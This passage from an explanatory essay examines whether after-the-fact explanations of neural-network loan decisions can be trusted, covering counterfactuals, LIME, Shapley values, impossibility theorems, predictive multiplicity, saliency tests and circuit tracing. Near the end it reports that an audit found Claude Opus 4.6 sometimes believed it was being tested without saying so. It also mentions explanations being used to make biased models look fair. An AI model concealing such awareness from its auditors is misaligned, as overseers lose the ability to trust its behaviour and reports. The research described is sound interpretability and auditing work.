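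That result supports Górski's distrust of current methods but suggests a different remedy. If explanations fall short because nobody can tell whether they are correct, replacing them with justifications does not solve the problem. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that the right to explanation is reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning differ fundamentally. This may well be true of a demand for the network's reasons in a lawyer's sense, since a large network may never have had any. The Dun & Bradstreet standard can be read more modestly, as a demand for true statements about which data affected the decision and how. A good record is enough for some of these statements, such as those about the debt figure and the threshold. The rest depend on whether a method applied after training can correctly report what a large network did, which no court in these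 cases had to decide.

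## Proofs and arguments about what an explanation can show

A bank that can't interpret its network can still experiment on it by changing an applicant's data, running the network again and seeing how the estimate changes. The best-known after-the-fact explanations come from doing this systematically. They have exact definitions, so it's possible to prove what an applicant can and can't conclude from them.

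### Counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations are the kind that the Court of Justice suggested in the case about the phone contract. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that turns someone down on an income of £30,000 and would have approved her on £45,000. To find such a statement, software keeps the trained network fixed and searches for a new set of inputs, x′, that lies close to the applicant's real inputs, x, but produces the output she wants, y′. It looks for the x′ that minimizes

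λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the network and d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of d, a technical setting, determines which of several true explanations a customer receives. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by a measure of how much that input usually varies among customers (the median absolute deviation), then add up the results. This favors explanations that change only one or two inputs. In the two-unit network from the loan example, the applicant would reach the threshold if she owed 2,300 euros less or earned 4,500 euros more. Suppose the typical variation is 5,000 euros for debts and 8,000 for income. The distances are then 0.46 for debts and 0.56 for income, so the bank's letter mentions her debts. If incomes varied by 12,000 euros, the distance for income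 would drop to 0.38 and the letter would mention her income instead.

The search can also return people who couldn't exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. With a simpler distance measure, the search gave one student a race of 0.3, although only 0 and 1 have a meaning, and another a grade average of −1.6. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search kept changing black students' race to white, which showed that the network relied on race. Even if every counterfactual had left race unchanged, the network could still have relied on it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

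### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", rests on the idea that a complicated curve looks almost straight from close up. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and has the network score each one. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, giving more weight to the copies that resemble her most. In symbols, it picks the formula g that minimizes

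Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z runs over the altered copies, and Ω penalizes complicated formulas. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the applicant grows, and σ sets how far the neighborhood extends. The applicant gets the weights in g as her explanation.

Seeing which inputs a model relies on can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting". In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were in the atheism group.

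But the width of the neighborhood can reverse the explanation. The second loan applicant earns 10,000 euros and owes 20,000. Close to his real income, every extra 10,000 euros lowers his score by 0.25. Once his income passes his debts, however, one of the two units switches on and the score climbs. A line fitted evenly to incomes from zero to 40,000 euros therefore rises by 0.25 per 10,000. If the neighborhood were that wide, he would read that income helps and miss the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful line where a model bends sharply near the person, and they suggest reporting how well the line fits.

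### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide the difference between a model's estimate for one person and its average estimate among the model's input features. Their method, SHAP, is among the most widely used for feature attribution.

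Suppose the bank has a bigger network that does take late payments into account, and that its estimates average 84% across all customers. The applicant's is 74%, so there are ten percentage points to explain. The software takes some of the facts from her file, fills in the rest with values from other customers, and averages the results. With three facts there are eight combinations (the numbers are fictional):

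| Facts taken from her file | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Income | 86% |
| Debts | 80% |
| Late payments | 78% |
| Income and debts | 83% |
| Income and late payments | 81% |
| Debts and late payments | 70% |
| All three | 74% |

How much her income matters depends on what else the network knows. It adds two points if it is the first fact and four if it is the last. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the facts could arrive. If v(S) is the average estimate for a set S of facts, and there are n facts in total, the value of fact i is

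φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. For three facts the weights in the first bracket are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

- Income: 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = +3.0
- Debts: 1/3 × (−4) + 1/6 × (−3) + 1/6 × (−8) + 1/3 × (−7) = −5.5
- Late payments: 1/3 × (−6) + 1/6 × (−5) + 1/6 × (−10) + 1/3 × (−9) = −7.5

The three values add up to −10, which is the whole gap. With twenty facts there would be more than a million combinations, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

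Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have three attractive properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features.

The applicant could easily misread the −7.5 for late payments. It compares her with the bank's other customers, many of whom have also paid late, so it doesn't mean that a spotless record would earn her 7.5 points. The result also depends on how the software fills in the facts it treats as unknown. Lundberg and Lee define the values using customers who share the known facts with her, then often simplify by treating the facts as independent. Under the original definition, late payments could appear to count against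 her even in the small network that never receives them as an input. People who pay late tend to owe more, so learning that she has paid late lowers the expected estimate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found this problem. A correct calculation could therefore produce the bank's false letter about late payments.

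### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large class of feature attribution methods, an applicant can't use the attribution alone to answer questions such as whether a slightly higher income would have raised or lowered her estimate.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives values that add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for a comparison group. If the model's output is just a sum of one-feature formulas, a linear method gives each feature the value it would have had on its own. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method, which adds up the network's slopes along a path from a reference case to the person's data.

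Two further assumptions are that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes people outside the range she is asking about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to follow any given pattern near her and a different one, made of straight pieces, farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

Now suppose someone has to judge from the attribution whether the estimate rises or falls with income. Her specificity is the chance that she recognizes a rising model, and her sensitivity is the chance that she recognizes a falling one, each measured on whichever model is hardest for her. The theorem's conclusion is that

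specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

To see why, suppose two banks look only at income, and each gives an applicant an estimate of 74% against an average of 84%. Since income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be −10 points at both banks. But the estimate climbs steadily with income at one bank, while at the other it dips just above the applicant's income of 32,000 euros before climbing again. A small raise would therefore improve her estimate at the first bank and lower it at the second. The proof extends this to any number of features. An attribution partly reflects how the model treats people very unlike the applicant, and a flexible model can treat those people in whatever way produces the required total.

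This result concerns the worst case. It shows that a bank can't vouch for its Shapley values without knowing something more about its network, but not that any particular bank's values are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, using a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient. The attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their experiments on trained networks broadly agreed with the theory.

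Completeness is nearly the same as the first property on Lundberg and Lee's list. They proved that Shapley values are the only fair way to divide the ten points. But the applicant wanted to know what would happen if her income changed, and no division of the ten points is guaranteed to show that.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which its appendix on the proofs argues is bleaker. Even when the model is a very simple function with a single group of correlated features, a list of separate values, one for each feature, can't represent it. The paper proposes giving one value to the whole group instead.

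The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover several cases. If the model is a plain weighted sum, attributions do reveal its behavior, because it behaves the same way everywhere. This gives some support to the demand for readable models, since restricting the model before training removes the flexibility the proof depends on. For very small changes, the slope of the network at the applicant's own data gives the right answer, but she may need to pay off 2,300 euros, and the slope can change over that range.

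The most general escape is to ask the network directly. Suppose its output can't change faster than its input, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% could move the output by more than 1%. By the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ

which passes 90% after only five trials. The test never raises a false alarm about a feature that the network ignores. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and checking ten together takes about 20,000 runs. That is still very little for a bank that scores 100 million customers a day. It has to have kept the version of the network that made the decision, but nobody has to be able to read it.

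### What a suspicious explanation proves

Even an accurate explanation may not be evidence that the bank should change its mind. Freiesleben and colleagues show this by turning their distinction between misjudging a person and misjudging what her data support into exact definitions:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicant if she will in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ. Here x is her true data, p(x) is the real share of people with such data who repay, and τ is the bank's threshold.
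- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

She has grounds to contest the actual decision if it differs from either of the correct ones. Freiesleben and colleagues place two weaker levels below these two. At the weaker levels, the fault lies close to her case in the data but perhaps not in the case itself.

| Level | What is wrong | What can establish it |
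|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overruling evidence that the model didn't use |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her true data support | Wrong input data or predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some set of data close to hers | A counterfactual that clashes with a correct intuition |
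| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives a wrong estimate for some set of data close to hers | A LIME result that clashes with a correct intuition |

The intuitions are ordinary rules of thumb, such as that nearly identical people should get the same answer. A counterfactual can conflict with this rule because it describes someone almost identical to the rejected applicant who would get the loan. If the intuition is correct in this case, the model must have judged one of them wrongly. The applicant will assume that the mistake was refusing her, but it may have been approving the other person.

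Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a toy example. Each applicant has a single score x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates that chance as 2x for scores up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x above that, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. Applicants with these two scores should get the same answer, but both should be refused, because their true chances of repaying are below 0.5.

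LIME results are weaker still. They rely on the intuition that more of a good thing, such as income, shouldn't hurt. At 0.60 the toy model's estimate falls as the score rises, and LIME shows this exactly. If LIME gives a negative weight to a feature that should help, and its line fits the model closely enough, then at least one nearby estimate must be wrong. Here many are. At 0.55, for example, the model gives 0.90 instead of 0.55. Yet the model correctly approves everyone from 0.50 to 0.70, so nobody in that range has a wrong decision to contest. The loan applicant whose raise counts against him has likewise found a real fault, but his estimate is 22% against a threshold of 80%, so a repaired model might well refuse him too.

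The same team found a real clash in a well-known data set of 1,000 German credit applicants. They trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree turned down a person who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the size of the loan a positive weight. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more would get the loan approved, but the lender could reply that it should have refused both requests. The case isn't typical, because the team searched all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual, and the tree was right only 68% of the time, compared with 70% for approving everyone. It does show that neural networks aren't the only models that can have absurd rules.

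Intuitions about who should be treated alike can also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can sign a contract. Any lender that uses a threshold must also reject some applicants who are almost identical to ones it approves, so a nearby counterfactual is often not a sign of error.

This reasoning is sound, but its standard is high because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify *overturning* a decision. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to justify a review, and the German applicant could meet that standard. Huang and Grote also consider the counterfactual "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview." Freiesleben and colleagues leave this kind of counterfactual aside, along with other ethical objections. It concerns the decision itself rather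 than a neighboring case. If the law forbids the use of race, the rejected candidate has a strong objection even if the model is accurate.

### Predictive multiplicity

If a bank trains the same kind of network twice on the same data, but from different random starting weights, the two networks may be equally accurate overall yet disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

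Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 38 approve the applicant while 62 refuse her. Given her data and the threshold, only one answer can be epistemically correct. If it is to approve, 62 models are wrong. If it is to refuse, 38 are wrong. So whichever answer is right, a model drawn at random from the 100 errs with a probability of at least 0.38. In general,

chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that approves and the share that refuses

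This result doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it does assume that the data on file are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others, so that the choice amounts to a random draw. If the 100 models stand in for all the models the bank might have trained, the figure is an estimate from a sample, and the true share of approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 48%.

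The bound describes the draw before anyone knows which model came up, so it also doesn't mean there is a 38% chance that this refusal was wrong. Once a model has refused her, the refusal is either correct or incorrect, and nobody can tell which from the split between the models. If all 100 models refuse her, the bound is zero, but they could all be wrong.

The bank might reply that most of its models refuse her, so it will follow the majority. The bound then doesn't apply, because the bank is no longer using a random draw. This reply seems fair if all the estimates lie between 78% and 82%, since every model then places her near the borderline. If they range from 40% to 95%, they are too scattered to be much of a guide, and it would be more sensible to have a person look at the file. A bank that reported only the count of 38 to 62 would hide this difference.

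Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report multiplicity to the people affected, using models sampled without regard to the individual, so that the lender can't pick a convenient set. They concede that training many models, all meeting the same fairness standards, could be a heavy burden, and for a network of 330 million weights it certainly would be. The burden is much lighter if the bank plans for it and keeps the alternatives it trains during development.

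### Wrong data and overruling evidence

The argument from wrong data is simpler. If the applicant proves that her file is out of date, and the model approves her when given the corrected figure, the refusal is epistemically contestable. This argument assumes that the model is right about people with her true data. A bank can hardly dispute that assumption, because it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable.

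Researchers disagree about how people should find mistakes in the records used to make decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals, because people might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of entries. Huang and Grote reply that errors are fairly random, so a counterfactual may not mention the wrong entry. They would let people check the record instead. Checking is clearly better for a form with 20 entries. If a network uses years of card payments, few people could check everything, and some indication of which entries mattered would help. In both cases, people need what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets them try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

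The last kind of evidence concerns information the model didn't use. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient whom a hospital's model flags as at risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, the model wouldn't have flagged him if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is reasonable in general, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied, and so which fact about himself to bring up, although the counterfactual doesn't prove an error.

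Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model makes the best possible use of its information. As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of 0.5 but not for the bank's 0.80. Suppose 200 applicants look the same on file and 170 of them would repay. The bank approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into 100 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank now refuses the second group and makes 80 mistakes, because it approves five people who default and turns away 75 who would have repaid.

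The theorem holds if each mistake is weighted by its cost to the bank. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as losing a good customer. Counting each lost customer as 1, the total cost falls from 120 (30 defaults × 4) to 95 (5 defaults × 4, plus 75 lost customers). More evidence is still better for the bank, but applicants as a group may not welcome it.

Someone who has been refused a loan has little to lose by bringing new evidence. But if that evidence is a signed contract for a better-paid job, the bank's model has no input for it, so nobody can simply run the model again. She has to persuade a person that the contract raises her chance of repaying above 80%, which requires a review procedure and a reviewer with the authority to approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to apply its own principles correctly and will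 listen. They leave open what should happen if the lender would rather not find out whether it has applied them correctly.

### Are people owed an explanation at all?

All of this assumes that people are entitled to explanations. As Huang and Grote recount, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh used what she calls informed self-advocacy to defend that right in 2022. People need to understand the rules they live under so they can plan to meet their goals, and they need to be able to object when someone applies those rules to them badly.

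One of her examples is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs. Employers screened him out because of his personality test results, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. To make such a claim, a candidate needs to know that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He must then show that his illness caused the poor result and wouldn't have affected his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to help show this, but without the explanation he might never have thought to look for them.

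Critics answer that this holds software to a higher standard than people. As with Górski's judge, nobody expects a loan officer to trace a decision through his brain. Huang and Grote cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019) on this double standard. They also cite later critics who think the right would demand more transparency than public agencies, service companies or even good scientists provide. Taylor (2024) prefers to assess the effects of these systems on society, and adds that explanations can miss the factors that made the difference to a decision. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right altogether.

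Human explanations are poor evidence of what someone was thinking. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, calls people "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterward. It also points out that explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients.

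Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society usually demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when there is something to gain from finding an error, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A refused loan easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for the applicant to meet, because the refusal alone doesn't show that the lender used an outdated debt figure. American law sometimes eases this burden. If an employer's decisions exclude one race far more often than others, the statistics alone can be enough to require the employer to explain those decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI, for now, to a standard similar to the one for people.

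The double-standard objection works well against a demand that every network be readable, because no human decision-maker meets that demand. It is weak against a demand for records and reviews. An applicant can ask a loan officer what information he had, show him her receipt and appeal to his manager. Equal treatment would give her the same options when a network decides. In some respects, there is reason to expect more from the network. Testers can easily run the same application through it 20,000 times with small changes, which they can't do with a loan officer because he would remember the earlier versions. A fault in a shared model also affects everyone it scores, not just the customers of one branch, as a loan officer's strange prejudice would.

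Huang and Grote leave open whether the right exists and look for a way to preserve people's ability to contest decisions despite these criticisms. They turn to counterfactuals because these seem to avoid the critics' main complaints. Counterfactuals take little computation and don't require anyone to examine the network's inner workings, and even children can reason about what might have been. But Huang and Grote doubt that a single counterfactual is enough. A lender could choose the most convenient of the many true counterfactuals. A model might also reject a black woman whom it would have accepted only if she were both white and a man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations as well as single traits, and ten protected traits make 1,023 combinations.

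They propose letting people put their own questions to the model and providing case workers who know which questions are worth asking. They acknowledge that this costs money, may expose trade secrets and could help well-off applicants game the system, but they don't say how much cost would be too much. The number of questions also has to be limited, because an outsider with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information about other people.

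That limit matters because the brute-force test, which the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out, can take thousands of runs. An applicant who can ask only a handful of questions can still find out whether she would have got the loan with debts of 6,000 euros, because that takes only one run. But she can't search the model for faults she has no reason to suspect, so the bank or a regulator has to do that for her.

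## Experiments that test explanations of already trained networks

Researchers have no list of a network's true reasons, so they have to test after-the-fact explanations indirectly. They can change something that a faithful explanation has to depend on, such as the network's weights, and see whether the explanation changes too. They can also compare several explanation methods on the same decision, or intervene partway through the computation.

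### Scrambling the weights

One of the best-known experiments of this kind tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that because a network's weights hold what it has learned, replacing them with random numbers should make a faithful map look very different.

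The researchers tested several networks, including Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones that recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing. They scrambled the weights in the layer nearest the output first, then worked back toward the input until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3 they did this in 17 blocks, redrawing the map after each one and measuring how similar it was to the original. They also tried scrambling one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

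Some methods, including the plain gradient and GradCAM, produced maps that changed as they should when researchers destroyed parts of the network. The plain gradient is the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel, and GradCAM uses the slopes at a late layer to produce a coarse map. But Guided Backpropagation, which calculates slopes while discarding negative values at each ReLU, produced nearly the same map however much of the network the researchers destroyed. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no trained network. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", even if the network can no longer recognize birds.

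In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of them. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If a method gives much the same explanation whether a network was trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses or with randomly assigned ones, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

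The maps from two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, still looked similar after the scrambling, but the pattern of plus and minus signs no longer matched the original. The loan example shows how this can happen. In the two-unit network, the applicant's score rises by 0.75 for every extra 10,000 euros of income and falls by 1.5 for every extra 10,000 of debt. Multiplying these slopes by her income and debts gives +2.40 and −1.35, as in the table of routes. If scrambling the weights changes the slopes to −0.6 and +0.4, the products become −1.92 and +0.36. Income still has the larger effect, because her income (3.2) is much larger than her debts (0.9), so a chart that showed only the sizes would look plausible. But both signs have flipped, and the applicant needs the sign to know whether her income helped or hurt her.

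*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later made the verdict on individual methods less certain by showing that the outcome of the test depends on the task and the pictures. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so it was possible to check whether a map highlighted the object that determined the answer. The maps from both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and looked different from those of an untrained network. This evidence gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

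The choice of similarity measure matters too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling test to an image network designed to be easier to interpret. It found more similarity between the maps with one standard measure of correlation than with another, but still treated the similarity as low enough to pass.

The test is therefore better at raising doubts about a method than at certifying one. A method that passes responds to the network's weights, but it may still give a wrong account of what they do. Adebayo and colleagues designed the test to work for any explanation method, so a bank could apply it to the software that produces its refusal letters. If scrambling the network's weights left the letters much the same, the bank should not send them.

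### Different methods, different reasons

With no correct answer to check an explanation against, a bank might hope to use several methods and trust what they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, but 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

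The interviewees cared most about which factors came top, whether each one helped or hurt, and in what order they came. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the top k factors from each of two explanations and calculates

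feature agreement = number of factors on both lists / k

Suppose one method lists the loan applicant's main factors as debts, income and late payments, and another lists late payments, income and the age of her account. Two of the three factors are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only factors that have the same position on both lists. Income is the only one, so rank agreement is 1/3.

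The team applied the measures to six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four data sets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, and did so across different types of models and data. In an online study, the team then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

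Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. LIME describes how the model behaves for inputs close to one person's, while Shapley values divide the gap between the model's estimate for her and its average estimate, so the two can put different factors first. Nearly all the interviewees understood that the raw numbers weren't comparable. A customer who receives a letter listing her "main reasons" gets no such warning, and a lender with six methods can choose the list that is easiest to defend. Worse, someone could make a biased model look fair. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which LIME and SHAP proved vulnerable to this "fair washing".

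*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. A bank might then face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The proposal also requires changing the network, so it doesn't help a customer whose decision came from an existing one.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found no standard procedure and no agreement on which measures to use. They also point out that when an explanation looks strange, a person can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. For example, an applicant who reads that a higher income hurt her chances can't tell whether the fault is in the bank's model or only in the letter's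 explanation of it.

### Tracing a circuit

The methods above summarize how a network's inputs relate to its output. Circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to recover the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the technique. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic was selling at the time.

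The first step is to build a replacement model with more readable parts. A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of units that process the information at each word. Those units tend to mix unrelated concepts, so the researchers train a second network to imitate the blocks using a much larger set of units, called features. Only about a hundred features are active at any one word, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. Training minimizes

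Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ × Σ tanh(c × w × a)

Here y is the original block's output and ŷ is the imitation of it. In the second sum, a is a feature's activation, w is the overall size of its outgoing weights, and c and λ are settings. The first sum penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty.

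On a smaller language model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original for only 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues limited the test to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copy the original's attention patterns. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, but only for that prompt. They compare this to approximating a curve near a single point, since the replacement and the original can diverge as soon as anything changes.

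The next step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The strength of each arrow is

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

This is the same kind of multiplication as in the table for the two-unit network. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the ones that contribute least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the behavior the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. A researcher then names the features by looking at texts that activate them, and groups related ones by hand.

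The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The last step is to test this hypothesis by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model and observing the effect on its answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

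The graph suggested that the model did some of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that pushed the model to name a capital city. Together these led to "Austin", and a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step also contributed.

The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. In the strongest test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

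This is much better evidence than a plausible heat map. The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, and the results could have contradicted the graph. If the model had relied only on a memorized sentence about Dallas, replacing Texas halfway through the computation should not have produced the capital of California.

The technique might also show things about a credit decision that are hard to learn by changing the inputs. Suppose a network refuses an applicant a loan, and has inferred from years of card payments that the applicant recently moved house. No single input records the move, and removing every payment connected with it would also remove other information. If researchers had found the features for a house move, they could suppress only those and see whether the network then approved the loan. Nobody in these studies has done this for a loan decision.

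### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. A company that has to explain every refusal can't choose only the explainable ones. The rate might be higher or lower for a credit network, but we can't tell from these two papers.

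The graphs also treat the attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affected the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain these patterns.

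The replacement model may also miss features, which would matter in a discrimination case. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often planned a rhyme before starting the line it would end, but they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned or the replacement model had missed the features. Similarly, a bank that finds no feature for ethnic origin in its credit network hasn't ruled out that the network uses it.

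Other researchers can at least check the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions of it for open models, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. These models are small compared with the largest current language models, but larger than the bigger of Nubank's two main credit networks.

### Reading activations directly

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model to describe activations in words. Their method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two copies of the language model under study. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

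In the example of three facts stored in two units, the activations for an applicant with an irregular income who has recently moved house are (0.5, 0.87). If the first copy writes "irregular income, moved recently", the second has enough information to recover those numbers. If the first copy leaves out the move, the second will rebuild (1, 0) instead.

But the pair would do just as well if both copies used "owns a boat" to mean an irregular income. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked its findings with independent methods, which is necessary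 for any description produced this way.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts at intermediate layers. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, explains that the book-length paper drew polarized reactions, partly because many readers thought the company was claiming that its models are conscious. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each number at one point in the computation affects each number further on. The lens averages these tables over many pieces of text. Some texts produce very noisy slopes, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, divide the activations into clusters and largely discard those that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used, though they present the work as preliminary.

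Both tools are based on the assumption that single units are too muddled to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire now disputes this in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most units are understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. His main example is InceptionV1, an early image network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer, but he finds that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

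If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip the replacement model and its errors. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and naming a unit is only part of explaining a decision. Someone would still have to find out which of the many named units made the difference for a particular applicant. His example is also evidence both for and against the claim that explanations have to be built in. The network became readable because engineers changed its design, but they did so to improve its learning, not to make it easier to explain.

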